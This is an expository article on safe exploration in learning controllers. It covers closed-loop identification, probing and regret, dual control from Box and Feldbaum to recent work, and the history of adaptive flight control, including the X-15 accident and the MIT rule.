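# Safe exploration by learning controllers that must keep producing output

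## Learning a system while it has to keep running

A learning controller is a program that steers a process and uses measurements of it to improve. Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions on the process while keeping it within stated limits. Learning and exploring safely are both harder when nobody can take the process offline for training. A chemical plant, a building's cooling system and a shop's pricing program all have to keep running while the controller learns how they respond, so the experiments happen in live operation and the owner loses some output to them.

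Engineers call the process being controlled the plant, whether it is a reactor, a building, a robot or a market. The controller is the rule that turns measurements of the plant into inputs to it. When the two run together, each affecting the other, they form a closed loop. A plant running without its controller is in open loop. A disturbance is anything other than the controller's inputs that affects the plant, such as a draught or a bad batch of raw material. Identification means estimating a model of the plant from recorded inputs and outputs. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) defines adaptive control as a set of techniques for adjusting a controller automatically, in real time, when the plant's parameters are unknown or changing.

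Stopping production to run a clean experiment is often impractical. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) lists the usual obstacles. Some plants are unstable in open loop, so experimenting without the controller is practically impossible. In others, the feedback is part of the equipment, and switching it off would cause damage. Most often, the data come from normal operation because production lines, heating systems and water works depend on feedback and a shutdown is expensive. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used to test monitoring methods, is unstable in open loop. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) warns that applying test inputs to its temperature risks thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reaction that produces it. The experiments in that paper varied a purge flow instead, with the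 controllers running.

### One plant, and least squares on it

Most of the difficulty already appears in a plant with a single measured quantity:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

Let x(t) be the deviation of a temperature from its target at step t, u(t) the heating or cooling that the controller applies, and w(t) the disturbance. The fraction of a deviation that persists to the next step is a, and the response to one unit of input is b. If a lies between −1 and 1, deviations die out without control and the plant is stable; outside that range they grow. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) studies this plant with a and b unknown, and mentions room temperature as an application.

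The standard way to estimate a and b is least squares: pick the values that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors, Σ [x(t+1) − a x(t) − b u(t)]². Setting the derivatives to zero gives two linear equations, with all sums running over the recorded steps:

â Σx(t)² + b̂ Σx(t)u(t) = Σx(t)x(t+1)

â Σx(t)u(t) + b̂ Σu(t)² = Σu(t)x(t+1)

The least-squares equations have a unique solution only if D = Σx² Σu² − (Σxu)² is not zero. D measures how much the input u varied independently of the state x. When D is close to zero, small disturbances produce large errors in the estimates.

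### How a working controller hides the plant

Suppose the controller applies u(t) = −k x(t), with a fixed gain k. Then Σu² = k²Σx² and Σxu = −kΣx², so D is exactly zero. Substituting the rule into the plant shows why:

x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t) + w(t)

Only the combination a − bk affects the records. Suppose a room has a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, a reactor has a = 2.1 and b = 2.0, and both run under the gain k = 0.8. Without control, the room loses heat and settles, while a deviation in the reactor more than doubles at every step. In closed loop, both have the coefficient 0.5, so no record of x and u, however long, can distinguish them.

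| Gain k | Room: a − bk | Reactor: a − bk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (controller off) | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1.8 | 0 | −1.5 |

An engineer who thinks the plant is the room will raise the gain to 1.8, which would cancel the whole predicted deviation and leave only fresh disturbance. If the plant is the reactor, the same gain multiplies each deviation by −1.5. A deviation of one degree becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, and a plant that had been well behaved becomes unstable. Acting as if the current estimate were exactly right, as this engineer does, is called certainty equivalence. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same ambiguity arises with any number of states and inputs, under any fixed rule that makes the input proportional to the state.

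Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. If the room had already been running at gain 1.8, every plant that fitted its records would satisfy a = 1.8b, so the ideal gain a/b would be 1.8 for all of them. This depends on the objective counting only the output. Tsiamis and colleagues show that when the objective also penalizes the input, some hidden changes in the plant alter the best gain, unless the best controller already removes the whole deviation in one step.

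*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) turns the distinction into a test. A plant passes if changes to it that are invisible under the optimal controller leave the optimal gain unchanged to first order. Liu's example has two states and an optimal gain of 0.3 on one of them. In the harmless case, the controlled state and the input both begin to influence the other state, in proportions that cancel at gain 0.3, and the optimal gain does not change. In the harmful case, the controlled state becomes both more persistent and more responsive to the input. These changes also cancel at gain 0.3, but the optimal gain moves by about 0.15 per unit of added response. The scalar plant fails the test whenever a is nonzero, the objective penalizes the input, and a and b are both free to vary.

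Training in simulation does not solve this problem. A simulator needs values for a and b, and if they are estimated from routine operating records, the room and the reactor fit those records equally well. A controller trained on the simulated room would start running the real reactor with a gain of 1.8. Training on both candidates at once would be safer, since any gain between 0.55 and 1.55 stabilises both, but the controller would perform worse than one trained only for whichever plant is real. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, described the transfer from simulation to real systems as a research area in itself, and stressed that robots need safety guarantees during learning as well as afterwards.

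### Probing and its price

The usual cure is probing, a deliberate variation of the input made in order to learn. Let the controller apply u(t) = −k x(t) + e(t), where e(t) is random, independent of everything else, with mean zero and variance s². The closed loop becomes

x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t) + b e(t) + w(t)

and b is now visible as the response to e. If the disturbances are independent from step to step, the variance of the least-squares estimate of b after N steps is about

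(variance of w) / (N s²)

With a disturbance variance of 1, s = 0.1 and N = 10,000, the standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) for b is 0.1, easily small enough to distinguish 0.5 from 2.0. The same records determine a − bk to within about 0.01, so nearly all the error in a comes from the error in b multiplied by k, which is about 0.08. Halving the error requires four times as many steps or twice the probing amplitude.

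The probing also moves the output. At gain 0.8 the long-run variance of x is (1 + b²s²)/(1 − 0.5²), so probing at s = 0.1 raises it by 0.25 per cent in the room and by 4 per cent in the reactor. The increase depends on b², which is unknown, so an operator cannot calculate it before doing some probing. A hundred steps at s = 1 give the same accuracy as ten thousand at s = 0.1 and add the same total squared deviation over the experiment. But in the reactor the variance during those hundred steps is five times its normal level, which matters a great deal if there is a temperature the reactor must not exceed.

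Probing also helps when disturbances persist. If a cold draught lasts for an hour, it lowers the temperature and the controller responds, so the input becomes correlated with the draught. Ordinary least squares then attributes part of the draught's effect to the input. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) removes this bias by using the injected signal e as a reference. For the scalar plant, this means estimating b as Σe(t)x(t+1) / Σe(t)u(t), which works because the draught is uncorrelated with e.

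Changing the controller's gain is an alternative to random noise. In a lecture on the scalar case, Pelckmans (2010) shows that records taken under two different gains determine a and b uniquely. Moving the gain from 0.8 to 1.0 would be enough here, since the closed-loop coefficient would fall to 0.4 in the room and to 0.1 in the reactor. Switching the controller off, which sets the gain to zero, would also distinguish the room from the reactor, but in the reactor a deviation of one degree would pass forty degrees within five steps.

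*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that no probing is necessary if the controller is complex enough, or acts with enough delay, relative to the plant. For example, if the controller used yesterday's temperature instead of today's, a and bk would multiply different measurements, and least squares could separate them. At gain 0.8, that delay would leave the room stable but make the reactor unstable. Each of these methods makes the input vary in a way that the current state does not fully determine, a requirement that engineers formalise as persistent excitation.

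### Regret

To compare ways of learning, researchers put a cost on every step, commonly q x(t)² + r u(t)², where q and r are the weights on deviation and on effort. Regret is the total cost over T steps minus the expected cost of the best controller that knew a and b from the start. Tsiamis and colleagues split its expected value into two parts. For the scalar plant the split reads

expected regret = Σ (r + b²p) × [ s² + E (k̂ − k*)² x(t)² ]

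where E denotes the expected value, k̂ is the gain in use, k* is the best gain, and p is the weight that the next state carries in future costs (s, k̂, k* and p may all change from step to step). The s² term is the direct cost of probing. The other term is the cost of running with the wrong gain because the model is wrong. Probing less lowers one and, through poorer estimates, tends to raise the other. Dual control is the practice of choosing inputs with both effects in view.

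A regret figure means little unless we know which controller the learner is compared with. Liu compares the learner with every rule that knows the plant and uses only past and present measurements. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, compare it with the best stable controller of the form u = Kx that meets the same safety constraints as the learner. Schiffer and Janson consider linear controllers a weak benchmark, because the best safe linear controller can be far worse than the best safe controller of any kind. This is plausible for the scalar plant, because a fixed gain strong enough to control the temperature near its limit is stronger than necessary near the target and wastes energy there. The sequel under the same title, *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025), therefore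 uses linear controllers corrected to obey the constraints as its benchmark.

### What it means to stay within limits

Regret is summed over the whole run, so a controller can keep it low and still ruin one batch. Most work on safe exploration therefore adds explicit constraints, which vary in strength.

A robust constraint must hold for every disturbance in an allowed set. If the temperature may deviate by at most D and the disturbance never exceeds W in size, the controller has to keep |a x(t) + b u(t)| ≤ D − W. This guarantee requires a bounded disturbance, but common disturbance models, such as the normal distribution, have no largest value. Schiffer and Janson note that under such models no controller can guarantee that the temperature stays within a fixed range, even when a and b are known exactly.

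Chance constraints are weaker, requiring only that the limit hold at each step with probability at least 1 − δ. Hutchinson and colleagues use this form because it allows unbounded disturbances. The probability applies to each step separately, so with δ at 1 per cent, a run of 10,000 steps may contain about a hundred violations and still comply. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) instead guarantees that, with high probability, no constraint is violated at any time, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the similar requirement of staying in a safe set over the whole run. The stricter requirement leaves the controller less room to manoeuvre. With normally distributed disturbances, a 1 per cent risk per step requires the predicted state to stay about 2.6 standard deviations inside each limit. Keeping the risk at 1 per cent over all 10,000 steps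 requires about 4.9 if that risk is simply divided equally among them.

Schiffer and Janson constrain the expected next state to lie between lower and upper limits L and U, so that L ≤ a x(t) + b u(t) ≤ U. A controller can satisfy this constraint even when disturbances are unbounded. The disturbance can still push the actual temperature past a limit by up to the disturbance's size, so the user has to choose L and U with enough margin. If the disturbance has a maximum size W, moving both limits inward by W gives the robust constraint.

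Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, commonly uses an even weaker constraint, a budget on the expected total of violations over a run. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that meeting such a budget does not protect any individual run, and that satisfying a constraint now does not guarantee safety later. Suppose the reactor's limit is a deviation of 3 degrees and its cooling can supply at most one unit of input. At 2 degrees, the reactor is within the limit but cannot be kept there. Even with full cooling and no disturbance, the next three deviations are 2.2, 2.6 and 3.5 degrees.

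All of the step-by-step constraints depend on a and b, which the controller is still trying to learn. Suppose the temperature is 2 degrees too high and the expected next temperature must be within 2 degrees of the target. Any input from −7.6 to 0.4 meets this constraint in the room, but only inputs from −3.1 to −1.1 meet it in the reactor. A controller that cannot yet tell which plant it is running must keep all its inputs, including any probing, within the reactor's narrower range. To guarantee a starting point, Hutchinson and colleagues assume that the engineer already has a linear controller that stabilises the plant and meets the constraints with some margin.

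## 1957 to the 1970s: experiments inside production and the theory of dual control

In *Evolutionary Operation*, the statistician George Box (1957) proposed that factories should experiment all the time, during normal production. He blamed the slow improvement of industrial processes on a shortage of technical staff, and designed a kind of experiment that ordinary plant workers could run. He argued that running a process for its product alone is nearly always inefficient, because the process could also generate information on how to improve the product. He expected the method to turn up surprising effects for researchers to investigate, not to replace laboratory research.

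Box (1991) later made the broader claim, in *Quality Improvement*, that every system produces information on how to improve it as it operates. Under a fixed controller that information can be badly incomplete, as in the room and reactor examples, so the 1957 method depends on deliberately changing the settings.

### Evolutionary operation

The changes have to be small. A textbook chapter also titled *Evolutionary Operation* contrasts the method with ordinary designed experiments, which vary settings over a wide range and usually disrupt production. Small changes should, with luck, produce no extra defective goods. *Evolutionary Operations*, by Bender, Douglass and Kramer, recommends studying only one or two variables at a time and posting the results on a board in the plant.

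Suppose a batch process runs at 150 °C for 60 minutes. Workers make one batch at those settings, then one at each combination of 148 or 152 °C with 57 or 63 minutes. These five batches form a cycle. The plant repeats the cycle and averages the yields at each of the five points. After 16 cycles the average yields, in per cent, might look like this:

| | 148 °C | 150 °C | 152 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
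| 57 minutes | 80.2 | | 81.4 |
| 60 minutes | | 80.6 | |
| 63 minutes | 80.0 | | 80.8 |

The effect of temperature is the average of the two hotter points minus the average of the two cooler ones, or 81.1 − 80.1 = 1.0. The same calculation for time gives −0.4. After n cycles each effect compares 2n batches with 2n others, so if single batches have standard deviation σ, the effect has a standard error of σ/√n. With σ at 2 points, 16 cycles reduce the standard error to 0.5. The temperature effect is then two standard errors from zero, a common threshold for calling an effect real, while the time effect is less than one standard error from zero. The plant moves the centre to 152 °C, keeps the time at 60 minutes, and begins a new phase around the new centre. The first cycle gives no data for calculating σ, so Bender and colleagues take a value from earlier work.

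In *Process Improvement Through Evolutionary Operation*, Sorensen (1960), of U.S. Steel's research laboratory, recommended such trials because laboratory and pilot-plant results often need checking on the production equipment.

The effects of small changes take a long time to detect. Detecting an effect of 0.5σ at two standard errors takes (2/0.5)² = 16 cycles, or 80 batches, and an effect of 0.1σ takes 400 cycles, or 2,000 batches. These numbers are optimistic, because an effect whose true size is exactly two standard errors will fall below the threshold half the time. Detecting the 0.5σ effect nine times in ten takes about 43 cycles, or 215 batches. As with random probing, doubling the size of the change cuts the number of batches to about a quarter but increases the risk of spoiling some of them.

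The experiment can run with almost no lost output, though. As long as yield changes in proportion to the settings, the better corners make up for the worse ones. In the table, the average over all five points is 80.6, the same as at the centre. Losses appear as the plant approaches its best settings, where every corner yields less than the centre. If each corner yields half a point less, the average over a cycle stays 0.4 points below the centre for as long as the cycles continue. The workers can see this loss on their board by comparing the overall average with the centre, but they must judge for themselves whether another cycle is worth it.

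Batches also make the problem easier, because each one starts fresh. In a plant that runs continuously, an experiment leaves a deviation that the controller must then remove.

### Feldbaum's dynamic programme

In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum published two papers that treated experimenting and controlling as a single decision. In the lecture *Adaptive Control: A Perspective*, Åström (2018) summarises Feldbaum's principle as "control should be probing as well as directing". In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) say that a control has a dual effect when it affects both the state and the quality of later estimates.

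The usual example is the scalar plant of the previous section with a = 1 and b unknown:

y(t+1) = y(t) + b u(t) + e(t)

Here y is the deviation from target, and the disturbances e are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². Engineers call this plant an integrator. Without control, a deviation neither dies out nor grows, like the level in a tank whose inflow and outflow balance. If the sign of b is also unknown, no fixed gain k is safe, because 1 − bk lies between −1 and 1 only if k has the same sign as b.

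Suppose the controller's belief about b is a normal distribution with mean b̂ and variance p. After it applies u and observes the next deviation y′, the belief becomes

1/p′ = 1/p + u²/σ²

b̂′ = b̂ + (u p′/σ²)(y′ − y − b̂u)

The estimate moves in proportion to the prediction error. The increase in precision depends only on the size of the input, so an input of zero gives no information about b.

Now let Vₙ(y, b̂, p) be the lowest expected sum of squared deviations over the n steps that remain. Feldbaum's approach leads to the recursion

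Vₙ(y, b̂, p) = min over u of E[ y′² + Vₙ₋₁(y′, b̂′, p′) ], with V₀ = 0

This is a dynamic programme, which solves a long decision problem backwards from its last step. One calculates V₁ for every combination of deviation and belief, uses it to calculate V₂, and so on. The result is a table of the best input for every situation the controller could be in. Nobody has to decide separately how much to probe, because an input that raises the immediate cost is selected whenever it lowers p′ enough to reduce later costs by more.

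In the example, three numbers describe the plant's state and the belief about it. Tse (1974) explains in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* that, in general, an exact description of what the controller knows is either infinite or grows with time. The costs rarely have a formula, so they have to be stored in a table, which would be too large for any computer. Tse's test plant had three state variables and six unknown parameters. Describing these by means, variances and covariances alone takes 54 numbers, and a grid with only ten values of each would have 10⁵⁴ entries.

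An exception is a linear plant with known parameters, normal disturbances and quadratic costs. In that case the input does not affect how accurately the controller can estimate the state, so probing would achieve nothing, and Tse notes that certainty equivalence is optimal.

In *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, Åström (1975) wrote that the problem of dimension was the main reason the intense interest of the 1960s ended in despair. He quoted the control theorist W. M. Wonham, who had concluded in 1968 that, for given computing power and control force, "little more can be achieved by subtle changes in control logic". Åström also objected that a dynamic programme for drifting parameters requires the statistics of the drift, which an engineer who does not know the parameters is unlikely to know.

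Industry instead used certainty equivalence in self-tuning regulators, controllers that re-estimate the plant at every step. These increased output in some plants. According to Åström's lecture, one that controlled an ore crusher in 1973 raised the crusher's power from 170 to 200 kilowatts.

### Caution against probing

For the integrator, the expected squared deviation at the next step is

(y + b̂u)² + p u² + σ²

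Certainty equivalence minimises (y + b̂u)² alone, which gives u = −y/b̂. The term p u² is a reason for caution, because a large input through an uncertain gain makes the outcome more uncertain. A controller that minimises the whole expression applies

u = −b̂y / (b̂² + p)

Engineers call this the cautious or one-step rule. It agrees with certainty equivalence when p is zero and acts more weakly as p grows. But it covers only one step ahead, so it leaves out the value of what the controller will learn from an input.

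Bar-Shalom and Tse separated these motives for plants in general. Their method approximates the expected future cost as the sum of a deterministic part, a caution term and a probing term. The caution term covers uncertainty that the present input cannot reduce, although the input can change how much that uncertainty adds to the cost. The probing term covers the uncertainty that will remain at later decisions, and a well-chosen present input can reduce it.

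They tried the method on a two-step problem with a single unknown response b. The plant kept 70 per cent of its state from one step to the next and received a constant push of 3.5 away from its target. In one case the expected response was −0.5 with a variance of 0.5. The deterministic part of the cost was lowest at an input of 2.53. The caution term lowered the best input and the probing term raised it, and the total cost was lowest at 1.33. The true optimum was 1.63, which Bar-Shalom and Tse found by simulating each candidate input 10,000 times.

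In six of their seven cases, a cautious method that allowed for uncertainty but ignored future learning had a lower cost than the probing controller. In the seventh, the expected response was exactly zero, so the only reason to apply any input was to learn. All four rival methods applied no input at the first step, learned nothing, and ended with an average cost of 24.10. The probing controller applied 2.40 and reduced the average cost to 18.70, against 17.60 for the optimum. The cases ran for only two steps, which left little time to use what was learned, so they understate the value of probing in a plant that runs for years.

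Tse calls learning accidental when it is a by-product of ordinary control and deliberate when the controller plans for it. In most of the seven cases, accidental learning was enough.

### The turn-off problem

Accidental learning fails when a cautious controller is so uncertain that it hardly acts. For the integrator with b̂ = 0.2 and p = 1, the controller's estimate implies about a 42 per cent chance that b is negative. Certainty equivalence gives an input of −y/0.2 = −5y, while the cautious rule gives −0.2y/(0.04 + 1), or about −0.19y.

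With σ = 1 and a present deviation of 1, the choices compare as follows:

| Rule | Input | Expected squared deviation at next step | Variance of the estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Cautious | −0.19 | 1.96 | 0.96 |
| Certainty equivalence | −5 | 26.00 | 0.04 |

The cautious controller barely improves on doing nothing. It also learns almost nothing, so at the next step its uncertainty is nearly as large and its input nearly as small. Certainty equivalence determines b almost exactly in one step, but only because it applies a large input without regard to uncertainty. It would apply −5 even if the variance were a hundred times larger. Much later, researchers used regret analysis to study how much performance certainty equivalence loses over a long run.

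The problem gets worse if b drifts, because each step then adds variance to the estimate. In the example, the cautious controller's measurement reduces the variance by about 0.036, so if drift adds 0.05 per step, the estimate deteriorates even while the controller is running. Once p reaches 4, with b̂ unchanged, the rule applies only −0.05y. In his 1975 survey, Åström called this the turn-off effect and noted that the input can stay close to zero for long periods.

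On an integrator, the effect eventually ends by itself. The uncorrected deviation wanders until it is so large that even a small fraction of it, applied as input, is informative, and control resumes after a damaging excursion. In a plant that settles without control, the deviations may never become large enough. DTU Compute's lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) recommend the cautious rule for constant or almost constant parameters but describe it as unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

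### The optimal rule for an integrator

The integrator is one of the few plants simple enough for Feldbaum's programme. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed the dual control law numerically and compared it with the cautious and certainty-equivalence rules. Rescaling the problem made this feasible, because the best action then depends only on the deviation in units of the disturbance, η = y/σ, and the estimate in units of its own uncertainty, β = b̂/√p. Even the sign of b is in doubt when β is 0.2, but it is practically certain when β is 5. According to Åström's 2018 lecture, a grid of 128 by 128 points was enough.

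Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control: A Way to Deal with Uncertainty*, gives a formula that approximates the solution for long horizons. The rule is u = −μy/b̂, so μ is the fraction of the certainty-equivalence input that the controller applies. For positive η and β,

μ = (0.56β + β²)/(2.2 + 0.08β + β²) + 1.9β / [η(1.7 + β⁴)]

For comparison, certainty equivalence has μ = 1 and the cautious rule has μ = β²/(1 + β²). The first fraction in the formula behaves much like the cautious rule. The second adds an input of size

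(σ/√p) × 1.9/(1.7 + β⁴)

which does not depend on the deviation at all. This is the probing. In the turn-off example it comes to about 1.1, even when the output is exactly on target and both simpler rules would do nothing. If the estimate were 2 instead of 0.2, with the same variance, the probing would shrink to 0.1, and at an estimate of 5 it would practically vanish.

At a deviation of 1, the optimal controller's formula gives an input of −1.45. The expected squared deviation at the next step rises to 3.6, nearly twice the 1.96 under the cautious rule, but in exchange the variance of the estimate falls by about two thirds, from 1 to 0.32. At a deviation of 0.1, the optimal controller applies −1.15, more than twice the −0.5 of certainty equivalence. At 10, it applies about −4.5, while certainty equivalence applies −50. Large deviations call for substantial inputs anyway, and these provide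 the information.

In his lecture, Åström points out a jump in the computed rule where probing begins. The formula also has a jump, because when the deviation passes through zero, the probing input changes sign without ever becoming small. A controller that responds smoothly to its measurements can only approximate such a jump.

In a simulation of 4,000 steps, the gain b varied tenfold in size and changed sign halfway through. Åström reports that the dual controller had little difficulty. It was already probing long before the sign changed, and it switched between caution and probing as b went through zero.

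A controller can also deal with an unknown sign without keeping beliefs about it. Åström simulated a rule that R. D. Nussbaum had published in 1983, in which the controller's gain swings between positive and negative values, with growing amplitude, for as long as the output stays away from zero. The controller recovered after starting with the wrong sign. Åström thought the rule was of more theoretical than practical interest, because its inputs can be violent.

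The plant also affects how much probing is worthwhile. If a were 0 instead of 1, each deviation would disappear by itself after one step. The best input would then be zero whatever the value of b, so the controller would have no reason to learn b.

### What later approximations keep

For larger plants, engineers have had to approximate. In the early 1970s, Tse and Bar-Shalom developed a method that describes beliefs only by their means and covariances. For each candidate input, it works out a nominal future course for the plant and approximates the cost of departures from that course. It then searches for the input with the lowest cost. This method keeps both caution and probing, but it was slow for its time. A run of 20 steps, with three states and six unknown parameters, took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108 computer.

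A simpler approach begins with the cautious rule and rewards accuracy directly. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, describes adding to the one-step cost a term for the quality of the parameter estimates, which has to depend on the input about to be chosen. For the integrator one could minimise

(y + b̂u)² + p u² + λp′

where the engineer picks the weight λ. With σ = 1, b̂ = 0.2, p = 1 and the output on target, nothing happens until λ exceeds 1.04. At λ = 4 the controller applies an input of about 0.98 in one direction or the other, and it continues to probe on target until the variance has fallen to about 0.29. This reproduces the jump and the gradual end of probing, without any dynamic programme. What it loses is the connection between λ and the actual value of information. The optimal rule derives that value from the remaining horizon and the plant, and here the engineer has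 to guess it.

*Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) kept the dynamic programme but replaced the table with a small neural network that approximates the costs. On an integrator with a time-varying gain, this controller performed much better than the cautious and certainty-equivalence rules.

Another option is to solve a short horizon exactly and repeat the calculation at every step. Wang, Colin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, did this for a plant without dynamics, whose best input is −θ for an unknown θ. The measured output is θu plus noise of variance 1, so larger inputs reveal more. With two steps to go and a belief with mean θ̂ and variance P, the best input minimises

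(u + θ̂)² + P/(1 + Pu²)

The squared term is the loss from not using the input that currently looks best, and the fraction is the variance that will remain after the measurement. For θ̂ = 0.1 and P = 2, the minimum is at u = −0.76, far from the certainty-equivalent input of −0.1. For θ̂ = 5 and the same variance, it is at u = −5.01, close to the certainty-equivalent input of −5, because that input is already informative enough.

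Wang and colleagues consider two steps the longest tractable horizon even for this problem. Over ten steps, they compared the repeated two-step rule with certainty equivalence, two schemes that add random inputs, and two standard exploration methods from machine learning. The results were encouraging, but Wang and colleagues stress that no approximation is sure to beat the others over a long run.

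### Dual control for exploitation and exploration

In some applications the plant is well understood, but the best place to steer it is unknown. The operating point at which a solar panel delivers the most power changes with the weather, and a robot tracing a gas leak has to find the source. Conventional controllers for such tasks add a small test signal, called a dither, to keep learning where the optimum lies. The designer usually fixes the dither in advance, so it keeps disturbing the output even when there is nothing left to learn.

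Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Control of Exploration and Exploitation for Auto-Optimisation Control with Active Learning*, propose a method without a dither. It originated in the search for sources of airborne releases, where each move of a robot should bring it closer to the presumed source and also reduce the uncertainty about the source's position. Usually abbreviated to DCEE, the method chooses the input that minimises the expected squared distance between the next output and the unknown optimum, taking into account the measurement that the controller predicts it will then make. That expectation has two parts:

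(next output − estimated optimum)² + variance of the optimum after the next measurement

Wang and colleagues derived the same expression from the exact two-step programme, if the input is read as the output. DCEE's choice is therefore optimal in their problem with two steps to go. Over longer horizons it is an approximation, because DCEE plans only as far as the next measurement. Unlike Wittenmark's approach, it needs no weight λ, because both parts are squared distances from the optimum.

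To estimate the variance, Li and colleagues run several estimators of the unknown parameters side by side and use the spread of their estimates, which takes less computation than the particle filters of earlier search methods. They prove convergence for linear plants, and in simulations of solar-power tracking their controller was more efficient than existing methods. This form of DCEE assumes that the plant's dynamics are known, whereas Feldbaum's controller had to learn how the plant responds to it. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known functions, with only the weights unknown.

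Recent work has also returned to unknown plants. In *Dual Control Revisited*, Rantzer points out that dual control is harder than the bandit problems of computer science, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In a plant, an action can change what the controller can learn later, measurements are often incomplete, and the model leaves out part of the dynamics.

Rantzer's example of incomplete measurement is an antenna that has to point at a target but can measure only signal strength. The signal strength shows how far off the antenna is but not in which direction, so the antenna has to move, perhaps the wrong way, to find out. *Minimax Dual Control with Finite-Dimensional Information State* (2024) treats this problem with a worst-case criterion instead of probabilities. The designer calculates the size of the controller's gain beforehand, and the controller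 learns, forgets and relearns the sign during operation.

For linear plants with several states and inputs, Rantzer proposes u = Kx plus an exploration input proportional to the size of the state. This exploration fades as the plant settles, whereas the optimal rule for the integrator keeps probing even when the output is on target, as long as b is uncertain. Rantzer's exploration goes in the direction in which past inputs have varied least, after discounting variation that the state explains. He proves that the closed loop tolerates dynamics missing from the model, up to a limit proportional to how thoroughly the inputs have excited the plant. Even for the most easily controlled plants his theorem covers, the tolerance it guarantees is less than 9 per cent of the excitation level, and he lists better bounds as future work.

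## 1960s to 1980s: why adaptive controllers became unstable in service

Engineers could not solve Feldbaum's dynamic programme, but their plants still changed while running. In the 1960s and 1970s they hoped to build a controller that would estimate its plant continuously, redesign itself after every new estimate and never need retuning. Most designs relied on certainty equivalence and did not deliberately probe the plant, so they learned only from the signals that normal operation supplied.

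Early work on adaptive control came mainly from flight control, because an aircraft's control surfaces lose nearly all their effect as the air thins. In a 2018 lecture, Åström called this period the brave era and described its method as "develop an idea, hack a system and fly it".

### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft launched from a B-52 bomber. The third X-15 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes. A simple model converted the pilot's stick movements into the response the aircraft should show. The controller multiplied the difference between desired and actual rotation by a gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly. Higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, so the MH-96 kept raising the gain until the control loop began to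 oscillate, then held the oscillation below a preset size. It used the onset of oscillation, rather than an estimated model of the aircraft, to determine how much gain the aircraft could take.

The system flew 65 times starting in December 1961, at altitudes up to 354,200 feet. NASA found that the aircraft's response stayed nearly the same in almost all aerodynamic flight conditions, and that the designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data. But pilot commands and stray signals sometimes lowered the gain at bad moments. At other times the gain rose above the critical level, and the aircraft's motions diverged. At high altitude the gain went to its maximum because the control surfaces had almost no air to act on. It had to come down as the aircraft descended and the surfaces regained their effect.

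On 15 November 1967 the third X-15 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe on the wingtip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the pitch and roll dampers disengaged. Adams switched his main attitude display to a second mode, and the evidence suggests he later responded to it as if it were still in its normal mode. The aircraft's heading drifted while ground control repeatedly told him he was in good shape. Just under four minutes after launch, he reported a spin.

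The aircraft came out of the spin after three revolutions, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a sustained oscillation, driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues say the adaptive system's oscillation caused the structural loads that destroyed the aircraft. They also cite the system's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, and a design that let a fault in the system interfere with the pilot's control. But they say the accident began with the arcing, and they criticise management for not requiring environmental tests of the experimental equipment. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Disengaging the MH-96, as Adams was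 supposed to do when he switched to manual control, would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the aircraft's anomalous behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96. Despite the accident, the adaptive controller planned for NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

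### The MIT rule and the speed of adaptation

Another idea from flight control, named the MIT rule after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adjusts the controller's parameters directly. The designer specifies a reference model with output y_m. The error is e = y − y_m, and each parameter θ moves in the direction that reduces e²:

dθ/dt = −γ e (∂e/∂θ)

The adaptation rate γ sets how fast it moves. A plant with one adjustable gain θ shows what can go wrong. Let r be the command, and let the plant and the reference model be

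y″ + y′ + y = θr

y_m″ + y_m′ + y_m = r

The correct gain is 1, and ∂e/∂θ equals y_m, so the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γ e y_m. Under a constant command the model output settles at r. Combining the equations then gives a linear system whose exponents s satisfy

s³ + s² + s + γr² = 0

All solutions decay to zero only if γr² is below 1. With γ = 0.1, a command of r = 3 gives γr² = 0.9, and the gain settles. A command of r = 4 gives 1.6, and the gain and output oscillate with growing amplitude, although the plant has not changed.

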